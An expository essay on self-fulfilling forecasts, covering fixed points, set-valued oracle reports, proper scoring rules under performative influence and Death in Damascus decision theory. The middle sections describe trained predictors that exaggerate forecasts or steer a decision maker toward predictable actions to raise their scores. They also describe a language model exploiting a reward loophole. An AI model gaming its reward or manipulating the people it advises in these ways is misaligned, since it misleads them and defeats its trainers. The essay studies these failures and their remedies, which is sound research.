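Suppose the agent puts equal weight on h and the true reaction function. For a forecast of 10%, the true function gives a 10% chance of a run and h gives 50%. The average is 30%, so the agent thinks that printing 10% would make the forecast wrong. The only fixed point of the average is 90%.

The agent therefore prints 90%, and under both hypotheses the chance of a run is then 90%, so their relative weights stay the same whether or not a run happens. The agent can keep making correct forecasts forever without learning that 10% would also have been correct. In this example, a weight of 16% on the false hypothesis is enough to cause this.

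Printing 20% a few times would reveal the mistake, because the true chance of a run would be about 16%, compared with the 55% that h predicts. But 20% isn't a fixed point of the agent's average, so the epistemic constraint forbids it.

Attracting fixed points are easier to learn, but only when the agent's forecast is already close to one. If an agent's average led it to print 15%, it would see runs about 12.5% of the time, which would favor hypotheses that lower the forecast towards 10%, but an agent that prints 90% would not see evidence that favors those hypotheses in this way.

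Demski's plan for the robot has the same problem. If the motor copies the robot's probabilities exactly, every prediction is a fixed point and none attracts nearby predictions. A robot that predicts movement 70% of the time and sees it 70% of the time can't tell whether its prediction caused that frequency or the motor would have run 70% of the time anyway. An engineer could build a motor that shifts each prediction towards the better outcome, so that only the best action is a fixed point. But the motor would need a way to determine which outcomes are better, and Demski points out that it might as well make the decision itself.

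In a review published with *FixDT*, a reader is more optimistic. The reader imagines an agent watching two devices, each with two positions. The agent controls one device and the other behaves like a fair coin, but the agent doesn't know which one it controls. If the controllable device exaggerates the agent's leanings, its extreme predictions are attracting, and over time the agent can tell from the record which device follows them. The reader sketches an argument that the agent will end up controlling the right device, and sees nothing wrong with considering only attracting fixed points. But in Demski's news network example, the forecast of no bank collapses is repelling, so this restriction would exclude the best forecast.

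*Agents as webs of beliefs*, a 2026 post that builds on *FixDT*, adds an objection about cost: to pick the best fixed point, an agent has to find all of them. The post would rather have the agent's desires pull gently on its beliefs. In its example, a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. She gives herself a 25% chance of training, and so a 12% chance of winning:

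0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12

Some researchers suggest that an agent can pursue a goal by believing in it more strongly than the evidence warrants. If the runner fixes her belief in winning at 28%, she can make her beliefs consistent again by giving herself a 75% chance of training. But the 75% depends on the 28%, which is arbitrary, and a runner who only wanted to win would train for certain. If she fixed her belief in winning at 50%, even a 100% chance of training would be too low to make her beliefs consistent, and she would have to distort her other beliefs.

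A weak upward pull on the belief in winning avoids both problems. Evidence holds the figures of 36% and 4% in place, but not her chance of training, because any value she believes comes true. Even a very weak pull can therefore move that chance close to 100%, much as the 1% bias did for the agent that copied its predictions. According to the post, this method may leave an agent stuck at a poor equilibrium because it can't jump to a better one.

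### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig thinks an oracle shouldn't choose among consistent answers, and he would rather leave it nothing to choose from. He worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any selection rule, for instance to bring about events that are easier to predict. Heitzig says that Bengio and colleagues would manage this risk with selection criteria that people write down in advance and can audit, such as a preference for the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm.

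In Heitzig's startup example, a reported success probability of 10%, 80% or 90% is correct once the founder and her investors have read it. An oracle that picks one of these figures makes a decision about her company that she didn't ask it to make. Heitzig has the oracle report a set of probabilities, C, and extends the reaction function to sets, so that f(C) is the probability of success after the oracle reports C. The baseline is f(∅), the probability of success after an empty report, which he sets at 40%.

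A natural first requirement, that f(C) belong to C so that the actual probability is one of those reported, is too weak. The sets {10%} and {90%} both meet this requirement, and so does the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1, which gives the founder no information. Picking the smallest set that meets it doesn't settle the choice either, because {10%} and {90%} are equally small.

Heitzig therefore requires *strong self-consistency*. A reader who receives a set may narrow it down and act on only part of it, so the report should remain correct whichever part she uses. It also shouldn't include any probability that no such reading would bring about. In symbols,

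C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

where C′ stands for any part of C, including all of it and none of it. The set {10%} fails this test. A founder who ignores the report has a 40% chance of success, and 40% isn't in the set.

Let F(C) denote the right-hand side, the set of all reactions to parts of C. A strongly self-consistent set is then a fixed point of F. Enlarging C can only add to the parts a reader might use, so it never removes members from F(C). The *Knaster–Tarski theorem* shows that a function with this property has a smallest fixed point, even if the function is not continuous.

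To show that F has a smallest fixed point, let K be the set of probabilities that belong to every set C for which F(C) lies inside C. At least one such C exists, because the set of all probabilities qualifies. K lies inside each of these sets, so F(K) does too, and therefore F(K) lies inside K. This makes F(K) one of the sets that define K, so K lies inside F(K). So F(K) = K, and K is the smallest fixed point because every fixed point is one of the sets that define K.

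Heitzig proposes that the oracle report this smallest set. To compute it, a program starts with the baseline, adds the reaction to the baseline, then adds the reactions to every part of the resulting set, and so on. The process may go on forever, approaching some values without reaching them, so he also includes those limits in the report.

Even the threshold agent, for which no single announcement is correct, has an answer of this kind. Suppose it picks heads 70% of the time if it announces nothing, and reacts to a set as it would to the set's midpoint. The smallest strongly self-consistent set is then {0%, 70%, 100%}. This report is correct but probably not useful.

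The answer for the startup is also awkward, because it excludes 80% and 90%, although both would be correct announcements. Heitzig assumes that vague reports unsettle the founder and pull her chances back towards 40%. The smallest set then consists of every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values such as 27%, 31% and 40%.

### What the user of an interval loses

Heitzig gets a tidier answer by allowing only intervals and making two assumptions about the reaction:

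- The reaction to a single number is continuous and never falls as the number rises.
- The reaction to a set stays within the range of the reactions to the single numbers in it.

The smallest strongly self-consistent interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated revision would reach starting there. If vagueness didn't unsettle the founder, she would answer "10% to 40%".

A founder who reads this may not realize that 40% was her chance of success only before she asked. Announcing 40% by itself would be incorrect, because it would lower her chances to about 31%. She also can't tell from the interval that a forecast of 90% would have come true. Heitzig defends leaving out 90% by arguing that someone who starts from the baseline and keeps asking would never reach it. That is reasonable if she wants to know what will happen, but she may have wanted to know which outcomes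 were possible.

The baseline also strongly affects the answer. With a baseline of 79%, the interval is 10% to 79%, and with a baseline of 81%, it is 81% to 90%. Although the oracle has nothing to choose, someone could turn its warning into an endorsement by starting a rumour that moved investors by two points before anyone consulted the oracle.

Heitzig offers a second version, in which the predicted range must include the baseline and every single-number prediction that would be correct. For the startup, the range is 10% to 90%. This version treats the fixed points evenly, but an investor who funds companies with at least a 50% chance of success couldn't act on that range. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so the designer must still choose, but people can inspect that choice in advance.

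An interval can be less precise than necessary even when there is only one consistent prediction. Every strongly self-consistent set contains the baseline, so the answer is a single number only if announcing the baseline leaves it unchanged. Suppose the contrary agent with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p picks heads 70% of the time when it announces nothing. Its only fixed point is 50%. Because its reaction falls as the announcement rises, it doesn't meet Heitzig's first assumption. If it meets the second, the same method gives a 32-point interval, from 38% to 70%, even though an oracle could have announced 50% and been exactly right.

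An oracle that announces intervals also needs to know the reactions to more possible reports. In whole percentages, there are 101 single numbers but 5,151 intervals, counting those that contain only one number. Heitzig lists as an open question how to estimate the reactions to reports that the oracle never makes.

Intervals seem most useful for warnings. A safety system that compares a single estimate of harm with a limit can only allow an action or block it. Heitzig suggests that a system given an interval could also defer the decision, and that it should judge the risk by the interval's upper end.

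### Letting history decide

If nobody sets a rule for choosing, the outcome depends on where the predictions started. In Demski's 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, characters argue about a machine that learns to predict whatever people ask it. An intern worries that several self-fulfilling predictions may be available and that the machine will have to choose among them. A mathematician points out that the learning algorithm only moves its predictions closer to past observations and doesn't look for fixed points. It may settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy, go in circles or wander.

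Such a machine can produce a bad outcome without anyone intending it. If its first forecast for the bank run is 61%, a series of individually reasonable corrections will raise the forecast to 90%.

When an agent chooses heads with exactly the probability it predicts, chance can determine which prediction it settles on. Suppose the agent's predicted probability of heads is the fraction of its choices so far that were heads, counting one imaginary heads and one imaginary tails at the start. Its first prediction is 1/2. If it picks heads, its next prediction is 2/3, and if it picks heads again, the next is 3/4. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The predictions always converge, but the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. An agent that has settled near 80% has a long record supporting its prediction, but that record is largely due to chance in its first few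 choices.

People who predict their own weaknesses may have several consistent predictions to choose from. *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of self-confidence. People who think they are competent expect to improve, so they work at it and do improve, while people who think they are incompetent see no point in trying and get worse. Both beliefs are true of those who hold them. The post advises choosing the most productive of such beliefs, and even claims that *akrasia*, acting against one's own better judgment, wouldn't exist in people who could predict themselves well enough.

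One commenter on the post objected that a person can know exactly what he will do and still wish he would do something else. Another compared a human being to two agents in one skull, one that writes blog posts and one that likes lying in bed and has at least partial control of the body. Predicting what the second agent will do doesn't stop it. The commenters doubt that "I will get up and work" is a fixed point of everyone's reaction function. If a man who is certain that he will work does so only 40% of the time, his certainty is mistaken, and choosing to believe the prediction doesn't make it true.

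*Agents as webs of beliefs* takes a position between these. It suggests that people act on what they expect themselves to do, and that their judgment of what would be best is only one influence on that expectation. Habits are another, so a person can see that a habit is bad, predict that it will continue, and continue it. A strong identity can instead sustain good behavior. The post mentions a former alcoholic who celebrates each milestone of sobriety and makes it central to his life story, which makes "I will not drink" a prediction he can rely on.

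*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a conflict between making a choice and predicting it. On one view, a person deciding what to do should treat the choice as her own and ask only what would be right. But people who know they procrastinate also have a responsibility to plan for it, which means predicting that they will choose badly.

Whether an agent should base its prediction on its past record depends partly on how many fixed points there are. Suppose a writer has finished two of her last ten drafts and gives herself a 20% chance of finishing the next one. If 80% is also a fixed point, relying on her record keeps her at the worse of two correct predictions. If 20% is the only one, predicting 80% is self-deception, and she would do better to ask an editor for a deadline. Her record looks the same in both cases because she expected to fail on all ten drafts. To find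 out which case she is in, she would have to start some drafts expecting to finish them and count how many she finished.

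## What scoring for accuracy rewards

People who train a predictor usually score its forecasts against what happens, and some human forecasters are paid the same way. Strictly proper scoring rules guarantee that an honest forecast has the best expected score only if the forecast doesn't influence the event. When an agent's announcement changes the odds of its own choice, a false announcement can have a better expected score than the only true one.

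### The quadratic and logarithmic scores

Suppose an agent announces a probability of heads and then picks heads or tails. A simple score is the probability it announced for the option it picked. If the real probability of heads is 70%, an honest announcement of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. But announcing 100% scores 0.70 on average, so this score rewards exaggeration.

The *quadratic score* doubles the announced probability and subtracts a charge that grows with confidence:

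score = 2 × (probability announced for the option picked) − p² − (1 − p)²

If q is the real probability of heads, averaging over heads and tails gives

expected score = q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

The first two terms measure how predictable the choice is. They sum to 0.5 for a fair coin and 1 for a certain outcome. The last term penalizes inaccuracy. If the announcement doesn't influence q, it affects only the penalty, so the best announcement is p = q. When q is 70%, announcing 70% scores 0.58, announcing 80% scores 0.56, and announcing 100% scores 0.40.

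The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability announced for the option picked, and its average is

expected score = q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The expected logarithmic score changes with p at the rate q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. Announcing p = q is again the only way to maximize the expected score, so both scores are strictly proper. They differ most when the agent announces certainty. An agent that announces 100% heads and picks tails gets −1 under the quadratic score and minus infinity under the logarithmic one. Developers use the logarithmic score to train language models to predict text.

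### A correct forecast that doesn't score best

Now let the announcement influence the choice:

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7)

Each percentage point added to the announced probability of heads raises the real probability by a fifth of a point. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies reactions of this form, in which the real probability is a weighted average of the forecast and a fixed number. Here the forecast has a weight of 20%, and the only fixed point is 70%.

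To find the announcement with the highest expected quadratic score, write p as 0.7 + x. Then q is 0.7 + 0.2x, the announcement is off by 0.8x, and

expected score = (0.7 + 0.2x)² + (0.3 − 0.2x)² − 2(0.8x)²

= 0.58 + 0.16x − 1.2x²

The expected score is highest when 0.16 − 2.4x = 0, which gives x = 1/15. The agent therefore scores best by announcing about 76.7%, after which it picks heads about 71.3% of the time.

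| Announced heads | Real probability | Predictability | Penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.580 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.591 | 0.006 | 0.585 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.597 | 0.013 | 0.584 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.615 | 0.051 | 0.564 |

Exaggerating raises the agent's expected score because it makes the choice more predictable. For a small exaggeration x, the gain in predictability is roughly proportional to x, but the penalty is proportional to x², so a slight exaggeration incurs almost no penalty. An agent that announces 76.7% may know that the real figure will be 71.3%.

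Announcing 70% is performatively stable because it is a fixed point. Announcing 76.7% is *performatively optimal*, meaning that it has the highest expected score, counting its effect on the odds. Under the logarithmic score, the optimal announcement is about 75.2%, which leads to heads about 71.0% of the time.

If announcing a higher probability makes the agent less likely to act, the score can reward announcing a probability below the real one. For example, suppose an agent that announces p acts with probability f(p) = 0.87 − 0.5p. Its fixed point is 58%, but it gets the best expected quadratic score by announcing 56%, which raises the real probability to 59%.

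### How large the error can be

To prove that no strictly proper score avoids this problem for every reaction, Oesterheld and colleagues start with an agent that acts exactly as it announces, so every announcement is correct. Under any strictly proper score, some of these announcements earn more than others. They pick one that earns less, say 70% heads, and one that earns more, say 100%, then change the agent so that its real odds are pulled slightly from its announcement toward 70%. Now only 70% is correct, but if the change is small enough, 100% still earns more. For example, if the odds move a tenth of the way toward 70%, announcing 100% leads to heads 97% of the time and earns 0.94 on average under the quadratic score, while announcing 70% earns 0.58.

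They also show that, for a randomly drawn smooth reaction function, a correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being optimal, under mild conditions on the distribution. At such a fixed point, a small change in the forecast has no first-order effect on the inaccuracy penalty, so the fixed point can be optimal only if the change also has no first-order effect on predictability. Under the quadratic score, this happens at even odds or where a small change in the forecast has no first-order effect on the agent's choice probability. The contrary agent with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p is an exception because its fixed point is exactly 50%.

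The size of the error depends on both the agent and the score. Let G(p) be the expected score of a correct forecast p. For an optimal report p,

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L × ‖g(p)‖ / γ

- *L* is the sensitivity of the agent's odds to its announcement.
- *g(p)* is the gradient of G, which shows how quickly the reward for correct forecasts changes as the forecast changes.
- *γ* is the curvature of G at p, which determines how heavily the score penalizes a small misreport.

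The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the quadratic score with two options, the bound limits the error to L times the distance between the announcement and 50%. In the example, that is 0.2 × 26.7, or 5.3 points, which equals the agent's actual error. When L is below 1, the bound divided by 1 − L is an upper limit on the announcement's distance from the fixed point. In the example, that limit is 6.7 points, which equals the actual distance.

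With linear reactions and two options, the error can reach half the slope, or 10 points for a slope of 0.2. An agent with that slope and a fixed point of 87.5% scores best by announcing 100%, and then picks heads 90% of the time. In numerical tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that their bounds are tight up to a slope of 0.5, where the error can reach 25 points. At steeper slopes the largest error shrinks, because reports can't exceed 100% and the actual probability follows them more closely.

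For two outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on L can make the error as small as desired by choosing a score for which g is small compared with γ everywhere. If the slope of G at p is e^(Kp), the curvature of G is K times the slope, and the error is at most L/K. With L = 0.2 and K = 20, the error is at most one percentage point. The agent in the example would then announce 71.25% and pick heads 70.25% of the time.

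Guaranteeing a small error makes the stakes extremely uneven. With K = 20, a small misreport is penalized about 22,000 times as heavily when the real probability is 75% as when it is 25%. For an error limit of a tenth of a point, K is 200 and the ratio has 44 digits. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has stakes that differ exponentially, even within the middle range of probabilities. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another, and an AI system trained this way might learn to be accurate only where the stakes are high.

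With three outcomes, making the stakes uneven doesn't help. For any given sensitivity L, there is an error that no proper score can rule out, and when L is small, this error is at least proportional to L. So a designer who wants accurate odds for rock, paper and scissors can't get them just by choosing the right score, unless they know more about the player's reactions.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the quadratic score to see how large the errors typically are. For each outcome, they randomly drew the distribution that would follow if the forecaster announced that outcome with certainty. Any other announcement led to a mixture of these five distributions, weighted by the announced probabilities. They generated 1,000 such reactions and dropped 52 that took more than 120 seconds to solve.

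In the remaining 948 runs, the mean distance between the optimal report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, about the error from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. This error was below 0.042 in a quarter of the runs and above 0.138 in another quarter. The mean distance between the optimal report and the fixed point was 0.152. The position of the fixed point affected accuracy more than the agent's sensitivity to its own report did. The average sensitivity was fairly high, at about 0.56, so an agent whose reports barely influence its choice should make smaller errors.

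### Why extreme predictions score well

When an agent has several fixed points, none of them incurs the inaccuracy penalty, so their expected scores differ only because some make the choice more predictable than others. Under the quadratic score, a correct forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.52, and a correct forecast of 90% has one of 0.82. For every strictly proper score, the expected score of a correct forecast, G, is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upward. With two outcomes, the fixed point with the highest expected score is therefore always the one with the lowest or the highest probability.

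Scores that treat heads and tails alike favor the fixed point farthest from 50%. An uneven score can favor one outcome instead. The exponential score above always gives a correct forecast more points when the probability of heads is higher, so a designer who adopts it to reduce errors also gives the forecaster a reason to bring about heads.

Exaggeration and the preference for extremes can combine. The newspaper that forecasts a bank run would get its best quadratic score by announcing that a run is certain, which would raise the actual chance to 94.6%. An agent that announces its odds and then follows them exactly, using a random number generator, scores 0.5 if it announces even odds but 1 if it announces either option as certain. Rewarding this agent for accuracy therefore gives it an incentive to stop choosing at random.

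### Withholding credit for influence

The expected quadratic score changes with the announcement at the rate

4(f(p) − p) + 4f′(p)(p − 0.5)

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The first term is the gain from matching the odds as they stand. The second is the gain from moving them. At 70% in the example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.16, so a learner that follows the whole expression raises its announcement. If it follows only the first term, it stops at a fixed point.

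Programmers can remove the second term with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating how to improve the score. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson point out that ordinary training on observed outcomes has the same effect, because it also treats each recorded heads or tails as a constant.

Other training methods bring the incentive back. In *policy-gradient* methods, common in reinforcement learning, a program samples whole answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the agent in the example sometimes announces 70% and sometimes 76.7%, the second announcement scores slightly higher on average, so training makes it more likely. Treutlein and Hudson give two more examples. A system may learn a table of average scores for each announcement and pick the highest-scoring one, or developers may try many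 training settings and keep those that produce the best scores. Either procedure selects for influence even if no single update takes it into account.

A trained model may also search for high-scoring predictions by itself. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists this as one way manipulation could arise without anyone intending it. Another is that a model trained only on historical data, which it couldn't influence, might start to exploit its influence after release.

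Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the restriction to the entire training process, which they call *consequence-invariant*. Their predictor trains on a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between versions by comparing how those versions' forecasts turned out after release. Later events can enter the data set for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations. If no answer is consistent, the separate program that decides what to publish can pick the answer with the smallest remaining error. Heitzig would put his set-valued reports at the same stage.

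*No-regret learning* withholds credit by changing the standard of comparison. Treutlein and Hudson compare the forecaster with an expert who knows the odds that the forecaster's announcements produced. After an announcement of 76.7%, this expert would say 71.3% and expect a score of 0.591, while the forecaster expects 0.585. This difference is the forecaster's regret, and it adds up to about 5.7 over 1,000 rounds. A forecaster that always announces 70% scores less in total but has no regret. Treutlein and Hudson show that, under some technical conditions, average regret goes to zero exactly when average prediction error does. The result depends on judging the expert by the odds the forecaster produced. If the expert is judged by the odds its own forecasts would have produced, a forecaster with no regret may instead end up at 76.7%.

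### Competing predictors

A forecaster has little reason to distort a report that hardly affects the event's probability. In Treutlein and Hudson's model of a *prediction market*, each trader submits a forecast and is scored on it, and only the weighted average of the forecasts influences the event. Suppose 100 equal traders forecast the choice in the example. Each controls 1% of the average, so moving one forecast by one point changes the real probability by 0.002 points. In equilibrium they all report about 70.05%, and the real probability is about 70.01%. This protection against distortion disappears if the traders coordinate or if one person controls many of them.

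Hudson's proposal in *Joint Scoring Rules* works with as few as two predictors. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's, so the scores sum to zero. If one predictor makes the event easier to predict, both accuracy scores rise and the gain cancels out. Suppose two predictors announce 70% and 76.7% for a third agent's choice, and that agent reacts to their average as in the example. The average is 73.3%, and the real probability is about 70.7%. The exaggerating predictor is off by six points and the other by less than one, so the exaggerating predictor scores about −0.007.

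The theorems in *Joint Scoring Rules* concern advice about decisions. A decision maker asks how likely a good result is under each available action, then chooses. Suppose the probability is 50% for action A and 25% for action B. If a single predictor reports both honestly, the decision maker takes A and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it falsely reports 20% for A but stays honest about B, the decision maker takes B and the expected score rises to −0.56, because B is more predictable, though worse for the decision maker.

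Hudson proves that zero-sum scoring removes this incentive if the decision maker acts on the most favorable forecast for each action. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and all predictors honestly forecast that action's results. The proof assumes that all predictors know the true probabilities. Forecasts for the other actions may be wrong, because the results of those actions are never observed. Hudson also proves that among scores that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum scores can give this guarantee.

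Hudson also tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favored actions with higher predicted value. To make manipulation as easy as possible, Hudson included each forecast's effect on the decision in the training calculation.

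With ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the actions taken, partly because they influenced the decision maker to take predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kept improving. Hudson's second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two differing predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the influence term from the calculation. The results held under several changes to the setup, but Hudson calls the environment a toy and lists predictors with different information as an open theoretical question.

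### When the predictor makes the choice

The theorems about optimal reports also apply to self-prediction as long as the agent's choice follows a fixed reaction function, because their proofs don't depend on what produces the outcome. But they assume that the forecaster influences the outcome only through its report, whereas an agent that predicts its own choice can also raise its score by choosing differently.

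Suppose the agent has announced a 70% chance of heads. Under the quadratic score, heads scores 0.82 and tails scores 0.02. A policy-gradient method that scores the announcement and choice together will therefore make heads more likely. As heads becomes more likely, higher announcements score better, and training pushes the agent towards always announcing and picking heads.

*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) analyzes an agent that controls its choice in this way. A worker says how likely she is to take photographs in the daytime or at night, and her employer pays her for accuracy on top of what the work is worth to her. There is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Working in the daytime is worth 10 to her in sun, 5 in cloud and 0 in rain, and working at night is worth 0, 5 and 8.

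If she planned to work by day in sun, work at night in rain, and toss a coin when it was cloudy, the correct announcement would be an 80% chance of daytime. But once she has announced 80%, daytime work earns the larger bonus, so on a cloudy day she would rather work by day. With a maximum bonus of 5, she does best to announce 90% and always work by day when it is cloudy. With a maximum of 10, she does best to announce 100% and work by day even in the rain, giving up work worth 8 to her to earn the bonus.

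Oka and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper score, the worker's best announcement is always correct. She can fix a plan and then announce the odds it implies, so a false announcement only lowers her pay. This is consistent with the 76.7% example because the agent there can't hold its choice fixed while it changes the announcement. Oka and colleagues also prove that randomizing never earns the worker more than the best plan without coin tosses. A score can therefore make self-predictions accurate by changing the behavior they describe.

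Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) faced a similar problem when they trained a language model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. With only a quadratic penalty on the stated confidence, the model could earn the maximum reward by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. They added a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If an answer has probability r of being right and the model states that probability accurately, the expected reward is r − r(1 − r), or r², so answers that are more likely to be right always have a higher expected reward. If the penalty were logarithmic instead, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a certainly wrong one.

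In tests on a set of factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 for the model trained with this reward and 0.37 for a model trained only to answer correctly. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. The model stated its confidence after its answer, so the stated number couldn't change whether the answer was right. When an agent announces its odds before choosing, the announcement can affect the choice it is meant to predict.

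The remedies also differ in how well they fit self-prediction. A stop-gradient can block credit for the announcement's effect on the choice, but a language model announces and chooses with the same parameters, so training the announcement may still change the choice. Zero-sum scoring is designed for predictors that only predict. If one of them also makes the choice, it can choose whatever makes its rival's prediction look wrong.

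A method from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* suits self-prediction better. The paper proves that no ordinary score, calculated from a forecast and a single outcome, rewards correct forecasts for every kind of influence. It then proposes estimating the forecast's error from several outcomes. If an agent makes n separate choices after the same announcement p, and a fraction h of them are heads, the penalty is

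(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1)

The second term cancels the part of the squared difference that comes from chance, so the average penalty is (f(p) − p)². It is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else, which removes the rewards for exaggeration and for extreme fixed points.

Two choices are enough for a score that favors neither heads nor tails when the announcement is accurate. If the agent announces a 70% chance of heads and then chooses twice, the penalty is 0.09 for two heads, 0.49 for two tails and −0.21 for one of each. When the agent picks heads 70% of the time, the average penalty is zero, and neither option lowers it. When it picks heads more often, tails has the lower average penalty, so training on this score would push its odds back towards 70%.

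The method needs repeated outcomes, so it works for a language model but not for a forecast of a single bank run. It can also still give an agent a reason to prefer certainty. An agent that can't tell whether announcing 70% would lead to heads 60% or 80% of the time expects an average penalty of 0.01. If it is sure it would always pick heads after announcing 100%, it expects no penalty for that announcement.

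## Decision problems in which a predictor anticipates a randomized choice

A scoring rule rewards an agent for predicting its own choice. Philosophers have mostly studied cases in which someone else predicts the choice and the agent's payoff depends on that prediction. The agent's expectation about its own choice still matters in these cases, because it is evidence about what the predictor foresaw. So when that expectation changes, a different option may look best.

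### Death in Damascus

The best-known case comes from Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book that he compiled weeks ago from highly reliable predictions. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo, and he will die if he is in the city named in the book. In the old story behind the case, the man flees to Aleppo and finds that Death had expected him there. *Death in Damascus*, a web page on the story's origins, traces it to a play by Somerset Maugham and to earlier sources.

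Suppose that dying costs the man 10 and the ride costs 1. Let p be his *credence*, or degree of belief, that he will go to Aleppo. If he trusts the predictions completely, p is also his credence that the book says Aleppo. His expected costs are

cost of Aleppo = 1 + 10p

cost of Damascus = 10(1 − p)

If he is sure he will stay in Damascus, his expected loss is 10 from staying and only 1 from riding to Aleppo, so he should ride. If he is sure he will ride, his expected loss is 11 from riding and 0 from staying, so he should stay. If p is his probability of riding, the two losses are equal when 1 + 10p = 10 − 10p, which gives p = 0.45 and an expected loss of 5.5 in either city. A man who always picks the option that looks better is the agent that does the opposite of the forecast, with a threshold of 45%.

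The balance point depends on how accurate the predictions are. If they are right 90% of the time, whichever city he chooses, his credence that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.8p, and staying and riding are equally good at p = 43.75%. If they are right only 55% of the time, staying is at least as good as riding whatever he expects to do, so the problem no longer arises.

These calculations follow *causal decision theory*, which judges an act by what it would bring about. The man can't change what is in the book, so he weighs each possible entry by his present credence in it. *Evidential decision theory* judges an act by the outcomes that are likely given that one does it. With perfect predictions, riding then means a loss of 11 and staying a loss of 10, so on this theory he should stay and avoid the ride. More deliberation wouldn't change this, so only the causal theorist has trouble deciding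 in this version of the case.

### Choices that survive being made

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, called a choice *ratifiable* if it still looks best to the agent when he supposes he has decided on it. Neither city is a ratifiable choice. But suppose the man decides to let a spinner send him to Aleppo with probability 45%, and Death's book names Aleppo with the same probability. Both cities then have an expected loss of 5.5, so he can't do better than use the spinner, and his decision is ratifiable.

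This works only if Death responds to the spinner's odds in that way. If the book always lists the more likely city, it lists Damascus, and the man would rather ride for certain. If the book always lists the city where the spinner will stop, he dies either way, and the ride adds to his loss 45% of the time. His average loss is then 10.45 with the spinner, compared with 10 for staying at home.

Even when the book matches his odds, 45% isn't the cheapest plan. He pays 1 if he rides, and he dies if he and Death are both in Aleppo or both in Damascus, so

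expected cost = p + 10(p² + (1 − p)²)

This is lowest at p = 47.5%, where it is 5.4875 instead of 5.5. But once he has settled on 47.5%, it is 5.25 if he stays and 5.75 if he rides, so he would want to drop the spinner and stay. In the terms of performative prediction, 45% is stable and 47.5% is optimal. An evidential decision theorist who counted the odds among his options would choose 47.5%, because his choice of odds is evidence about the book.

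Ratifiability can also point to a bad option. *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (Harper, 2022), a review of the debate, discusses an example by Anil Gupta. People who choose cigars tend to have a condition that would make cigarettes better for them, and people who choose cigarettes would tend to do better with cigars. For both groups, giving up smoking would be worst. Only people who choose not to smoke tend to be best off with their choice, so not smoking is the only ratifiable option. Andy Egan objects that a woman wavering between cigars and cigarettes has excellent reason to think that not smoking would be her worst option. Harper answers that a suitable mixture of cigars and cigarettes is also ratifiable, and clearly better for her. So an agent may have several ratifiable choices and need some other reason to prefer one of them.

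### Deliberation that changes its own evidence

Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as a process with many small steps. The agent starts with some credence about what she will do and works out which option has the higher expected value. Before acting, she raises her credence in that option a little, treats the new credence as evidence about the predictor, and calculates again. She reaches a *deliberational equilibrium*, a fixed point of this revision process, when the calculation gives her no reason to change her credence further.

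For the man in Damascus, riding looks better when his credence in riding is below 45%, so the credence rises. Above 45% staying looks better, so it falls. In an appendix to Harper's chapter, Skyrms proves that his credence converges to the balance point from any start strictly between 0 and 1, under any smooth rule that always moves it towards the better option. The proof is short. Let y be the credence minus 0.45. The square of y changes at the rate

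2y × (rate of change of y)

Except at the balance point, y and its rate of change have opposite signs, so their product is negative and the distance from 45% keeps shrinking.

With separate steps the man may overshoot. If he becomes certain each time that he will take whichever option looks better, his credence in riding alternates between 0% and 100% forever. Skyrms thinks a sensible deliberator would notice the cycle, and he adds a little memory to the model. After the first cycle the man moves only half of the way towards certainty, after the next a quarter, and so on. Starting from 50%, his credence in riding is then

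50%, 0%, 100%, 50%, 25%, 44%, 58%, 51%, 44%, 48%, 46%, 45%, ...

Skyrms proves that this procedure, too, always converges in problems of this type, whatever fraction one uses to shrink the steps.

### What indifference leaves open

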